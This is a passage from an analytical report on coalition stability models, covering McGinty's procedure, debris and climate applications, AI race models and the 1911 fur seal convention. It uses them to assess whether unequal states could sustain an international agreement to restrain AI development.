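Payments make many agreements possible, and the surplus test does not rank them. With equal stakes, any three of the five example states could sustain an agreement, so ten groups pass the test. Some would benefit the world a lot and others hardly at all, so an analyst has to list and compare them all.

### Listing every group

McGinty allowed for every possible group of unequal states in his 2007 model, and the procedure has four steps.

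1. List every group of states that could sign.
2. For each group, calculate how much every state restrains, what each member gets, and what each member would get by leaving.
3. Keep the groups whose surplus is zero or more. Then drop any group that could admit another state and still pass.
4. Rank the rest by the world's total restraint or total payoff.

Each extra state doubles the number of possible groups. Five states can form 32 (counting the empty group and groups of one), 12 states can form 4,096, and 20 states can form just over a million. A computer can easily list a million groups, but no computer could list all the groups that the 193 members of the United Nations could form. Analysts therefore merge countries into regions or leave small ones out.

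In the five-state example with equal stakes, only the ten groups of three remain after the third step. Groups of four or five have a negative surplus, and a pair always attracts a third state. The table shows five of the ten, with the payoff gain as a share of what full cooperation would add.

| Group | Share of world capacity (%) | Total restraint | Share of possible payoff gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
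| No agreement | – | 20 | 0 |
| C, D, E | 10 | 24 | 8 |
| B, C, D | 23 | 29.2 | 17 |
| A, D, E | 80 | 52 | 60 |
| A, B, D | 93 | 57.2 | 70 |
| A, B, C | 95 | 58 | 71 |

All six groups that include A bring total restraint to at least 52, while the four without A reach at most 29.2. The number of members does not predict this difference. Even if B, C, D and E could all sign without A, they would bring the total to only 35, while A and B alone would bring it to 38.

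McGinty applied his model to 20 unequal nations. With the benefit-cost ratio set to one, stable groups could close 47 per cent of the gap in emission cuts between no cooperation and full cooperation, and 72 per cent of the gap in payoff. For 20 identical nations, the figures were 5 and 9 per cent. He concluded that agreements can achieve a lot even when the gains from cooperation are large, the case in which Barrett's paradox predicts they achieve least. The group of A, B and C happens to do about as well, closing 48 per cent of the gap in restraint and 71 per cent of the gap in payoff.

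### The best group may not be the one that forms

Ranking the groups shows which one would be best for the world, but the states must also want to form it. With equal stakes, the surplus of any group of three is zero, so each member gets what it would get by leaving. A gets 3.3 in the group of A, B and C, and would also get 3.3 by staying outside an agreement among C, D and E.

Every state except A is better off if A, B and C sign. B gets 6.9 instead of 4.5, and C gets 7.5 instead of 4.1. D and E do best, getting about 11.5 each for staying out instead of 4.2 or 4.3 for signing. A is the only state with no reason to prefer this better agreement, but its signature is the one that matters. A would get 4.3 if B, C and D signed without it, which is more than it would get in any agreement it could sign.

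With the mixed stakes, A does slightly better by signing with B and C, which gives it at least 6.0, than by staying out while C, D and E sign, which gives it 5.8. It would still rather stay out while B, C and D sign, which would give it 7.3.

With proportional stakes, this problem does not arise because only the agreement of all five states passes both tests. Any smaller group could admit another state and still have a surplus.

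### Twelve nations and their dead satellites

Singer and Musacchio applied McGinty's procedure to real data. They counted launches into low Earth orbit between July 2001 and July 2009, treating Europe as one nation and including only a sample of the smaller launchers. Their 12 nations made almost 226 launches. The largest launcher made 76, or 34 per cent, and the two smallest made one each. They then scaled the launches down to three satellites a year, the number that enter a crowded band 900 to 1,000 kilometers up.

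Their estimate of the benefit comes from a model of how debris accumulates. A dead satellite left in the band may eventually hit a working one, which they value at $500 million, and create more debris. They put the present value of removing one dead satellite at $1 million, assuming that harm a year from now counts only 0.25 per cent less than harm today. A higher discount rate would make this number much smaller but would not change which groups hold, because benefits in their version are almost linear. If each removal were worth twice as much, every group would remove twice as many satellites and get four times the payoff.

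Of the 4,096 possible groups, 1,280 were stable in the simulation. The best one consists of the three largest launchers and the three smallest. It achieves 46 per cent of the restraint that all 12 nations would achieve together and 63 per cent of the payoff. The largest stable group has eight members (the seven smallest nations and the biggest one) but achieves only 30 per cent of full restraint.

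These percentages include what the nations would do anyway. The launch counts imply that, without an agreement, the 12 nations would achieve 19 per cent of full restraint and 33 per cent of the payoff. The best group therefore closes about a third of the gap in restraint and 45 per cent of the gap in payoff, somewhat less than McGinty's 20 nations.

The surplus formula, applied to the launch counts, shows how narrowly the best group holds.

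| Group | Members | Share of launches (%) | Restraint, as a share of full cooperation (%) | Surplus, as a share of the members' joint payoff (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0 | – | 19 | – |
| Seven smallest and the largest | 8 | 48 | 30 | 0.6 |
| Three largest | 3 | 64 | 44 | 3.9 |
| Three largest and three smallest | 6 | 66 | 46 | 0.3 |
| Four largest | 4 | 76 | 59 | −11 |
| All twelve | 12 | 100 | 100 | −39 |

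The three largest launchers account for nearly all of what the best group achieves. They would reach 44 per cent by themselves, and the three smallest nations add about two points. The smallest nations belong to the group only because the three largest have a little surplus left, and small nations can join until it runs out.

The middle-sized nations are too big for that surplus to cover. A newcomer reduces it in two ways. Every existing member has to remove more satellites for the newcomer's sake, so each would save more by leaving. The newcomer also has to remove about two thirds of its own satellites, when it would have removed only a few per cent on its own. Both effects grow with the newcomer's size, and the surplus of the three largest nations covers a newcomer with at most 4.6 launches over the eight years. The fifth-smallest nation had five. The fourth-smallest had four, as many as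 the three smallest together, and admitting it instead of those three would also give 46 per cent.

The largest nation pays all the others, because it has the most satellites to lose. Based on the same data, it gains about $57,000 a year by staying in the group and has to pay out at least $56,000 of that. The next two nations need about $45,000 between them, and the three smallest about $11,000. The sums are tiny because the agreement covers only three satellites a year. If more than 3 per cent of the money were lost in transfer, the group would not hold.

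Two nations in this group would each put a satellite into the band about once every 75 years. Singer and Musacchio set this aside, suggesting that nations could pool their obligations or link agreements for different orbits. Leaving these two nations out would make little difference to the orbit.

In this model each nation's stake is proportional to its capacity, as in the proportional version of the five-state example, but in that example the agreement of all five holds. The results differ because of the leader's size. A state with three quarters of the stakes can afford to pay everyone else, while one with a third can afford to pay only two large partners and a few tiny ones. If stakes in AI restraint followed compute, the United States, with 72 per cent of compute, would be much closer to state A than to the largest launcher.

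### Groups of regions in climate models

Researchers have also run the enumeration on climate models with estimated costs and benefits. In *An empirical test of new developments in coalition theory*, Finus, Sáiz and Hendrix (2008) divided the world into 12 regions and calculated emission cuts over 100 years. The European Union, the United States and Japan have the most at stake. China, the United States, India and a group of mostly poorer countries can cut emissions most cheaply.

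The next table compares some of the groups. Welfare is the world's benefit minus its costs over the century, in billions of dollars.

| Group | Regions | World welfare | Cut in emissions (%) | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0 | 6,460 | 7.4 | – |
| China, India and Eastern Europe | 3 | 8,124 | 9.3 | With payments |
| Kyoto members without the United States | 5 | 8,652 | 10.6 | No |
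| EU and China | 2 | 9,476 | 11.3 | With payments |
| Kyoto members with the United States | 6 | 9,987 | 13.6 | No |
| All regions | 12 | 18,838 | 31.9 | No |

The EU and China alone would do more than the five regions that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol after the United States withdrew. The EU cares a lot about emissions, and China can cut them cheaply. Without payments, the pair would break up because China would do most of the cutting for Europe's benefit. Finus and colleagues conclude that having the key regions in an agreement matters more than having many members.

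Their list of stable groups is probably too short. They tested four fixed rules for sharing the gains (equally, by population, by GDP, or with larger shares for poorer regions) but did not check the surplus. Like the conventional rules that failed in Colmer's example, these ignore what each region would get by leaving. Sharing by GDP made the EU and China a stable pair. Sharing by population stabilized a much weaker pair, China and the energy-exporting countries, with a welfare of only 7,204. The rules meant to favor poorer regions paid them so much that the rich regions left.

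The paper also let regions form several agreements at once, which gives twelve regions more than four million possible arrangements. The best arrangement that held had four agreements with nine members in total, including a group of the United States, Brazil and several fast-growing Asian economies alongside the EU and China. It brought welfare to 10,545, about a third of the way from no agreement to full cooperation. It held only if members could vote to keep newcomers out, which the usual test for outsiders does not allow.

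The ranking of these arrangements depends on whether an analyst compares restraint or payoff. One set of four agreements gives the world a welfare of 9,568, more than an agreement between the EU and China alone, but cuts emissions slightly less, by 11.2 per cent instead of 11.3. Singer and Musacchio also report that the two rankings can differ for some parameters, although their best group came first in both. Total restraint is the better measure of how much danger remains.

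The calculation may also have to be repeated over time. In *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested every possible group among 12 regions at each level of global warming. Where several groups held, they assumed that the one with the highest total payoff would form. In the five-state example with equal stakes, that assumption would select A, B and C, although A has no reason to prefer that group.

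In Cai and colleagues' model, the agreement shrinks as the danger grows. All 12 regions are members until about 2030, partly because the model gives only members a small boost to production. India leaves around 2046, when warming reaches 2°C and an abrupt, irreversible change in the climate becomes possible. A group of other Asian countries leaves after the simulated change happens in 2060. Cai and colleagues explain that warming widens the gap between what members and outsiders emit, which makes staying out more attractive. The chance of an abrupt change makes every region more careful, but it also leads some to leave, and on balance total emissions rise.

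The four rich regions (the United States, the EU, Japan and the other rich countries) stay in the agreement throughout, but the emission cuts depend mostly on the eight emerging and developing regions. An agreement among those eight would come close to the results of full cooperation, while one among the four rich regions alone would leave emissions and temperature close to what they would be without any agreement.

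Cai and colleagues also compared two ways of keeping members in an agreement: benefits for members and penalties for non-members. At equal strength, they produced agreements of similar size, but benefits led to a higher total payoff and penalties to larger emission cuts. The paper concludes that coalition size "is not a sufficient statistic for the success of climate institutions".

### The order in which states join

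Grabisch and colleagues modeled how states would arrive at one of the stable groups, which a list of those groups does not show. In their model, states join or leave one at a time. A state moves only if it gains, and states that gain more are more likely to move. The process stops when no state would gain by moving.

In the example, pollution harms countries 1, 2 and 3 but not country 4. Without any further incentive, every path ends with an agreement between two of the three vulnerable countries. Total emissions are then 14.4, compared with 15.7 without an agreement and 11.25 if all four countries cooperated. The pair that forms depends on who starts. Excluding paths on which some country would end up worse off than on its own, countries 1 and 2 end up together in 46 per cent of cases, 1 and 3 in 34 per cent, and 2 and 3 in 20 per cent.

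Grabisch and colleagues then add a penalty for leaving, such as damage to a state's reputation. Country 4 would gain 1.424 by leaving the agreement of all four, so that agreement holds if the penalty is at least that large.

Reaching that agreement is harder. If country 1, 2 or 3 starts the process, as happens in 81 per cent of cases, a second vulnerable country joins and the group stops growing. The third stays out. Country 3, for example, would get 2.56 outside the group and 2.41 inside it. A cost of leaving does not persuade a state to join in the first place. The agreement of all four forms only if country 4 starts it, although country 4 suffers no harm from pollution and loses with each new member. It starts because the model assumes that a state gets nothing until it forms a group of one. Without that assumption, country 4 would have no reason to go first unless the others compensated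 it, as the paper's sharing rule does.

In the five-state example, the cost of leaving would have to be large for the agreement of all five states to hold. With equal stakes and payments, that agreement is 16 short, so it would hold if leaving cost each member 3.2. A gets only 2.5 when there is no agreement, so the damage to its reputation would have to exceed everything it gets on its own.

A large state may be better placed to go first. *Side payments* uses data on countries' emissions, wealth and vulnerability to simulate how clubs form, and finds that one or two large emitters can start a club by paying others to join. The club grows to cover a substantial share of the world's emissions if the benefits of cutting them are at least about three times the costs. It grows larger if new members help pay the next ones to join.

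If small states sign first, they can block a better agreement. Suppose C, D and E sign in the five-state example with equal stakes. A cannot join them, because a group of four has a negative surplus, and total restraint stays at 24. D and E would give up their places to A and B, since D and E would get far more as outsiders. But D gains nothing by leaving alone. The stability tests cover only one state moving at a time, so they miss an exchange that four of the five states would want and that would leave A no worse off.

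The same thing could happen with the actual distribution of compute, if stakes follow world output. An agreement among the United States, China and the EU would bring restraint to about 53 per cent of what would be best for the world. An agreement among China, the EU and India, which has about 4 per cent of world output, could also hold, but it would bring restraint to only 25 or 26 per cent. The United States could not then join, because the four would be about 1.2 short of a surplus. It would also have little reason to join, since it would get about 4.2 outside that agreement, compared with 3.9 in one with China and the EU.

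## Checking whether rivalry over AI breaks the test

Every test so far is based on the assumptions that restraint is a good all states share and that no state loses anything because another is ahead of it.

That fits AI if the main danger would cross every border, such as an AI system that escapes its developers' control, and being ahead brings no power over others. It fits less well if governments expect AI to settle military or economic rivalries. A state that restrains itself then also lets its rivals gain ground, and a state that leaves an agreement gains a lead over the members that comply.

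### Outsiders who gain and outsiders who lose

A pact to hold back AI development makes outsiders safer without requiring anything of them, so they gain whenever another state signs. A club that shares chips, models or security leaves outsiders further behind its members. Eyckmans, Finus and Mallozzi (2012), in *A New Class of Welfare Maximizing Stable Sharing Rules*, say that a coalition has positive externalities if outsiders gain as it grows, and negative externalities if they lose. Price cartels have positive externalities, while trade agreements that put tariffs on outsiders' goods have negative ones.

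Pacts tend to stay small, while clubs tend to grow. Weikard (2005), in *Cartel Stability under an Optimal Sharing Rule*, the working paper behind his 2009 article, finds that if outsiders lose and members divide the gains so that everyone stays in, the only stable coalition is the grand coalition, which includes everyone.

The result needs a condition that Eyckmans and colleagues call superadditivity, which means that when a state joins, the enlarged club gets at least as much in total as the club and the newcomer got separately. Suppose the members of a club join one at a time. Each newcomer then adds at least what it would have had by staying out at that point. Since outsiders lose as the club grows, this is at least as much as the newcomer would get outside the finished club. The club's total therefore covers every member's free-rider payoff, so the surplus is never negative. The club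 can always take in another member, and it stops growing only when every state has joined.

Suppose each of the five example states, working alone, gets a payoff from AI equal to its capacity. Members of a club together get 10 per cent more than their combined capacity, and an outsider loses half a per cent of its payoff for each per cent of world capacity inside the club. If A, C, D and E form a club, they get 93.5 and B's payoff falls from 15 to 8.6. If B joins, the club gets 110. B needs only 8.6 of the extra 16.5 to match its payoff outside, so all five states can gain from B joining.

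Rivalry can remove this joint gain. Suppose sharing chips with B makes A lose its lead, and A values the lead more than B values catching up. If the difference is greater than 7.9, then A, C, D and E do better by keeping B out, even if B would accept very little. The United States is unlikely to invite China into a chip club for much the same reason. Eyckmans and colleagues also question the usual defense of the condition, that merged states can always go on behaving as they did when separate. That guarantees a joint gain only if the states outside don't change their behavior, and a rival might respond to a merger by speeding up.

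A chip club of all states would not restrain anyone by itself, but it could help a pact if members shared chips only with states that also restrained themselves. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that the states controlling the chip supply could refuse to sell advanced chips to an unregulated "compute haven" outside their agreement.

With equal stakes, D gets about 4 when there is no agreement and 11.5 as an outsider when A, B and C have one, so refusing it chips would have to take away more than 7.5 to turn that gain into a loss. The burden on D of all the restraint the world would want from it is only 1.5. Losing access to chips for frontier AI alone would therefore not hurt D enough, but losing the chips its ordinary businesses need might.

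### Adding a prize for leaving

A state that leaves a pact may gain a lead that it keeps even after the others react. To allow for this, an analyst can add a prize to the stay-or-leave test. A member then stays if

the others' capacity × its own stake² ≥ its own capacity × (the others' stakes)² ÷ 2 + the prize

The agreement between A and B with stakes of 0.40 and 0.20 held without payments, but a small prize is enough to break it. By leaving, A would lose 2.4 and save 1.5, so it leaves if the prize is worth more than 0.9, about a tenth of the 8.6 it gets in the agreement. B would lose 3.0 and save 1.2, so it leaves only if the prize is worth more than 1.8.

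Payments let a member that gains from staying in the group compensate one that would otherwise leave. Finus and McGinty find the surplus by subtracting free-rider payoffs, which the prizes increase. If the members' prizes add up to more than the surplus would be without them, no division of the gains will keep the group together.

| Stakes | Group | Total restraint | Most that the prizes can add up to |
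|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | A, B, C | 58 | 0 |
| Equal | A, B | 38 | 1.8 |
| Mixed | A, B, C | 67.25 | 0.1 |
| Mixed | A, B | 46.75 | 2.2 |
| Proportional | all five | 100 | 3.95 |
| Proportional | A, B | 81.4 | 5.1 |

With equal stakes, any prize breaks the group of A, B and C, and with mixed stakes almost any prize does. The agreement of all five states under proportional stakes has a budget of 3.95 for prizes, or about 8 per cent of the world's payoff from full cooperation. Since C, D and E are too small to win a lead, only A and B face a prize, and each prize could be nearly 2 before the agreement failed.

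Under all three sets of stakes, the pair of A and B withstands larger prizes than the bigger group, although it restrains less. A prize of 0.5 each for A and B would break both groups of three but neither pair. A narrow agreement between the leaders therefore survives rivalry better than a broader one, even when the broader one would do more for the world.

Rivalry can also be gradual rather than a contest for a prize, and gradual rivalry can strengthen an agreement. Suppose that for every unit by which A restrains more than B, A loses an extra 0.1 and B gains 0.1, and the reverse if B restrains more. Acting alone, A would now restrain by 22.5 units instead of 30, and B by 1.5 instead of 3. Inside the agreement, their gains and losses from rivalry cancel out, so they still restrain by 45 and 9.

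If A left, B would drop from 9 units to 1.5, and A would lose 3.75 as a result, including the ground it would lose to B. A would gain 3.4 by cutting its own restraint. With the rivalry, A's net gain from staying is therefore 0.4 instead of 0.9, while B's is 4.9 instead of 1.8. The surplus rises from 2.7 to 5.25, so with payments the agreement can withstand more strain than without the rivalry.

The effect of rivalry on an agreement depends on whether the other side can respond in time. If B can respond to each of A's steps with one of its own, A gains no lasting lead by leaving and loses much of B's restraint. If A can build a lead before B notices or reacts, the agreement's surplus must be large enough to compensate A for giving up that lead. The time between a breach and the response therefore matters as much as the value of being ahead.

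### What models of technology races add

In the treaty models, restraint itself burdens a state and rivals gain nothing from its sacrifice, whereas in most race models the only drawback of restraint is a lower chance of winning.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among any number of teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 1 − e if another team's does, where e is the enmity between teams.

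If enmity, e, is zero, no team cares who wins, and all take full precautions without an agreement. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If capabilities range from 0 to 1 and teams know nobody's capability, including their own, two teams at an enmity of 1 cause a disaster half the time and five teams 80 per cent of the time. If they know every team's capability, the figures are 67 and 83 per cent. For two teams that know each other's capabilities, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 67 to 42 per cent.

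This race is safer when the teams' capabilities are unequal. If capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity, so a leader that is far enough ahead takes full precautions. An agreement would therefore help most when two hostile rivals are close. The United States and China are much closer in capability than in their shares of compute.

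Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, instead assume that a higher score raises the chance of winning. They call a race decisive if a small lead makes victory much more likely, and find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. This changes the advice about information, because two states that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut corners to win. The first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive.

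A pact with inspections would reveal the same information, and the states would still have it if the pact broke down. The inspections would make the race that followed safer if luck played a large part in the outcome, and more dangerous if a small lead would be enough to win.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the safety of the race's loser affect the chance of a disaster. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's safety matters more relative to the winner's. Each state's precautions then protect both states, so rivalry adds to the free-rider problem rather than replacing it.

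Unlike the previous two models, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, lets a state catch up over time. Two states gain knowledge of a dangerous technology by chance, and in each period each decides whether to deploy it or wait until it understands the technology better. A disaster is worse for both than losing the race. Stafford and colleagues find that a laggard waits if enmity is moderate or if it is too far behind to have much chance of winning. A capable laggard facing a bitter rival deploys early, because it can win only by taking that risk. In that case, the danger falls if the laggard catches up.

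The prize for breaking a pact is therefore likely to tempt a hostile follower most when it is some way behind but could still take the lead. A follower with hardly any compute can't take the lead, so the stay-or-leave test doesn't need to include a prize for it.

The paper also shows why safety research can be a poor form of compensation. Making the most powerful version of a technology safer can persuade a state to deploy it instead of a weaker version that it understood better. In one example with low enmity, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can build if each such deployment carries a risk of disaster below about 17 per cent. Above that level, the laggard holds back and the overall chance of a disaster falls.

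### Whether a pact between the two leaders would hold

Two models from 2026 examine whether two rivals would hold back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), considers two unequal states that each either race toward superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) or pause. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure taken from surveys of AI researchers. The outcome depends on the gap between the states, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control of the AI, and the uncertainty over whether anyone can build superintelligence.

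They find four possible situations:

- Both states pause, because each thinks a catastrophe would cost more than winning could bring.
- Both race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- Both would rather pause together than race together, but each will pause only if it trusts the other to do so.
- The leader pauses and the laggard races, because the laggard sees a chance to overtake.

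When the leader holds back alone, the outcome resembles the five-state example with proportional stakes, where A stays in any agreement and B leaves. But B leaves because A provides most of the restraint without it, whereas the laggard here races because it might win. Paying B a known price for its restraint keeps it in the agreement. Paying the laggard works only if it values the payment more than its chance of taking the lead.

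Roussel and colleagues argue that a pause is becoming more likely because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite open letters from experts and polls in which most Americans favor delay. These are weaker evidence of how the governments that would have to sign see the issue.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms but think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop its AI, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower pace. Whenever the more capable firm's AI is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits.

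Suppose that both firms' profits grow by 20 per cent a year when both race, and that safety advances at half their top speed. If the firms start level and at the edge of safety, both do better when both keep pace with safety than when both race, provided the risk from racing is equivalent to more than 10 per cent a year. But they may race even when pacing would be better for both. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when the risk is low and only pacing is stable when it is high. In between, both are stable, and the firms may end up in either.

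Under pacing in this model, a firm that is behind always races, while the leader goes some distance past the safety level and then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. The leader therefore gives up its lead by pausing, which a government that values being ahead may refuse to do. Pacing is also harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest systems for a time, because a firm that cheats can then build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

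#### Verification and hardware

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers how technology might shorten that delay. A tamper-resistant processor on each AI chip could provide the guarantees by proving to other states what the chip had computed or by blocking certain computations.

Aarne and Petrie model two blocs that either keep an agreement or race. They conclude that even a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe could keep both blocs in the agreement if winning were worth about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power and the first to defect won no more than 75 per cent of the time. These values are close to the point where a bloc would defect. In a rough calculation where losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth nothing, a defector can expect 0.75 × 1.5 × 0.9, or about 1.01, times what it already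 has. It would stay only if it thought a catastrophe would be at least a little worse than losing.

The conclusion depends heavily on how much winning is worth. If it were worth three times the existing balance, the chance of catastrophe would have to exceed 55 per cent in the same calculation to restrain governments. A small risk is therefore unlikely to restrain governments that believe the winner would dominate the world, unless they think a catastrophe would be far worse than defeat.

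Aarne and Petrie think an agreement that only verifies compliance is probably more stable than one in which the chips themselves enforce the rules, even though a state could leave a verification agreement at any time. If one side breaks a verification agreement and the other detects it, the other can respond at once. If the chips enforce the rules, a state that has secretly found a way around them may gain a long lead while its rival is still trying to unlock its own chips, so hardware enforcement can increase the reward for cheating.

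They make an exception for a breach that could bring a decisive advantage before anyone could respond. With nearly real-time verification, the breach would have to bring that advantage within hours, which they considered implausible in April 2025. Verification also depends on whether states will accept the necessary monitoring, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats as a key question, separate from whether monitoring is technically possible.

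#### Threats and shared technology

A threat of force could also reduce the prize. According to Fudenberg and Koh, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) outlines how the threat of sabotaging or destroying a rival's data centers might sustain cooperation between the United States and China. This threat is in some ways easier to believe than the threat to abandon restraint, because disabling a rival's data center keeps the rival from pulling ahead, while abandoning restraint increases the danger to the state that does it.

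Sabotage might also give a follower with little compute some leverage over the leader. But it could start a war, and the follower would have to detect the breach in time. Fudenberg and Koh leave sabotage out of their model, in which firms can only change their speed. Aarne and Petrie similarly warn that militarily strong states that are falling behind in AI may feel pressure to use their military advantage while they still have it.

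*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022), a preliminary draft, proposes a bargain in which the leader shares some of its technology and the laggard stays out of the race. The bargain is modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power.

Paying the laggard to stop racing may not work. If the leader pays in installments, it will stop paying once it is so far ahead that the laggard can no longer compete. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and resume the race. Sharing technology instead keeps the laggard close enough to race again if the leader stops sharing, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep its promise.

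This weakens the earlier objection to compensating followers with chips. The capacity a follower gains is a disadvantage to the leader, but it also gives the follower security. In the five-state example with proportional stakes, where A pays the other four, the test assumes that A always keeps its promise to pay. If A can break that promise after pulling far ahead, chips or models may work better than money.

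Whether the bargain is possible depends on how far the laggard is behind the leader. If small advances in AI bring little benefit, the leader can persuade a laggard not to compete if it is far enough behind. If small advances and being first are both valuable, the laggard has to be close enough to force a deal, but not so close that it would rather race. Stafford and Trager find that such bargains can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

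None of these race models includes both several unequal states and a choice about whether to sign an agreement. The models with unequal rivals have only two players, and Armstrong and colleagues' model has many teams but no agreement. So the race models help estimate the size of the prize, but only the coalition test shows how a third or fourth state affects the agreement.

### What followers can do

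Diplomats call many of the states behind the two leaders middle powers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that scholars have not agreed on a definition, and treats France and Canada as borderline cases. France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere both release general-purpose models, but neither company reaches the paper's threshold on estimated compute.

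#### Catching up or building together

In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader sometimes won't bargain until a laggard is close behind. But few states can afford to catch up alone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* cites the high and growing fixed costs of the largest compute clusters as a reason for states to build one jointly, as European countries did with the particle physics laboratory CERN.

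A joint project could be dangerous if it adds a competitor to the race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with full enmity and no knowledge of capabilities, going from two teams to three raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 per cent. Merging the projects of states that would otherwise have raced separately lowers that chance. But hardly any middle power trains frontier models now, so a joint project is more likely to add a competitor than to remove several.

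#### Bargaining as one state

In the coalition model, followers gain more by bargaining together. With equal stakes, an agreement among all five example states falls 16 short of a surplus. If C, D and E act as a single state with a combined stake of 0.6 and a capacity of 10, the same agreement has a surplus of 7.2.

When the three decide separately, each compares staying with leaving while the other two stay. If all three would leave together, A and B would cut their restraint from 90 units to 36, and the three would lose far more. As a bloc, they could therefore offer up to 31.6 instead of 8.4, which would be enough to keep A and B in and leave 7.2 to offset a prize.

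But the bloc has its own free-rider problem. After the payments, its three members have at most 30.6 between them, or about 10.2 each. If C left the bloc, A, B and the pair of D and E could still hold an agreement, and C would get 15.3 without paying anything. D or E would gain about as much by leaving instead. The bloc lasts only if something other than this agreement binds its members, as the European Union binds its member states.

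#### Withholding what the leaders need

Some followers supply inputs that the leaders cannot easily replace. According to Aarne and Petrie, no state has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips, and states could arrange production so that none ever did. Each main supplier could then slow a leader that broke a pact.

In the five-state example with equal stakes, this works only if the suppliers can impose most of A's restraint without its consent. If they could force A to restrain by a certain amount even after it left the five-state agreement, A would save less by leaving. But the agreement's surplus would reach zero only if they could impose at least 64 of the 75 units of restraint it requires of A. If they could impose 30 units, A would still want to leave, and the others could not compensate it enough to stay.

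Supplier states would also lose sales, and the leader could retaliate or build its own factories. The suppliers can improve their chances by combining the threat with an offer of payment, because each unit they can impose beyond the 15 that A would choose alone reduces the payment A would need.

A draft treaty shows where such states might fit. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the United States and China lead the coalition and are the first members of its executive council. The authors keep the number of parties small so that the council can act quickly, but expect to admit others with significant power or specific leverage over AI development. By that standard, Taiwan and the Netherlands would have a stronger claim to admission than many larger economies.

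This kind of leverage may not last. Aarne and Petrie expect that lagging states may prefer to press for guarantees early, while they still have military and economic influence, because a leader that keeps developing AI may later have technologies that nobody foresaw when the bargain was made. If a follower waits to see whether it can catch up, the leader may by then no longer need its chips or consent.

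## Comparing the predictions with agreements among a few capable states

The payoffs behind these tests are invented or estimated, so it helps to compare the predictions with agreements that states made when only a few held the relevant capability. If the models are right, such an agreement should begin among the few states that can restrain the most. The states with the most at stake should pay those that would rather carry on, and an agreement that attracts many members without payments should require little of them.

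### Four states and the fur seals

The fur seals of the North Pacific breed on a few islands. Around 1900 most of these belonged to the United States and Russia, which could kill surplus young males there without shrinking the herds. Canadian and Japanese ships hunted the same seals at sea, where they killed nursing females and lost many of the animals they shot, and the herds collapsed. The United States and Russia had the most at stake, but the countries whose ships hunted at sea could do more to protect the herds by holding back.

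The United States, Japan and Russia signed the *Convention for the preservation of the fur seal and sea otter* in 1897. It could take effect only if Great Britain, which conducted Canada's foreign relations, also joined, and Britain refused. Canada had a sealing fleet to give up but no herd to protect, and the stay-or-leave test predicts that a state with capacity but no stake will stay out.

In 1911 all four powers signed the *Convention Respecting Measures for the Preservation and Protection of the Fur Seals*. Each gave up hunting seals at sea, and each state with a herd promised other signatories a share of its yearly catch on land. The table shows the percentage of each herd's skins that went to each state.

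| Whose herd | United States | Russia | Japan | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 70 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Russian | 0 | 70 | 15 | 15 |
| Japanese | 10 | 10 | 70 | 10 |

The surplus formula gives the same direction of payment. The convention let the United States stop the harvest if its herd fell below 100,000 seals, Russia if its herd fell below 18,000 and Japan if its herd fell below 6,500. If those counts reflect the relative sizes of the herds, the three owners had about 80, 14 and 5 per cent of the stakes, and Canada had none. If Canada and Japan each had half of the sealing ships, both would leave the agreement if there were no payments. With payments, the four states would have a surplus of 39 per cent of their joint payoff, and the surplus stays between 34 and 43 per cent however Canada and Japan divide the fleet. In the five-state example with proportional stakes, the agreement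 of all five states has a surplus of only 8 per cent.

The formula gives Canada and Japan larger shares than the four powers agreed on. Canada would have needed at least 25 per cent of the total benefit and Japan 22 per cent. If the three herds supplied skins in proportion to the counts, Canada got about 15 per cent and Japan, after deducting what it gave away, about 13. Sealing at sea may have been earning little by then, with so few seals left. The convention also made it harder for a state that stayed out to hunt seals at sea and sell the skins. The four states closed their ports to ships hunting at sea and refused to import skins from the three herds without an official mark showing that the owner had authorized the catch.

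#### Paying with a share of the benefit

In the models a payment is a fixed sum. The fur seal treaty instead gave Canada and Japan a share of the skins, which grew with the herd, so Canada gained a stake it had lacked and Japan gained a larger one. In the five-state example with proportional stakes, A and B cannot sustain an agreement on their own, because A's stake is five times B's and B leaves. If A gave B a permanent claim to 7 per cent of the world's benefit, their stakes would be 0.68 and 0.22, and both would stay without any further payment. A would still get 25.0, compared with 23.1 without an agreement.

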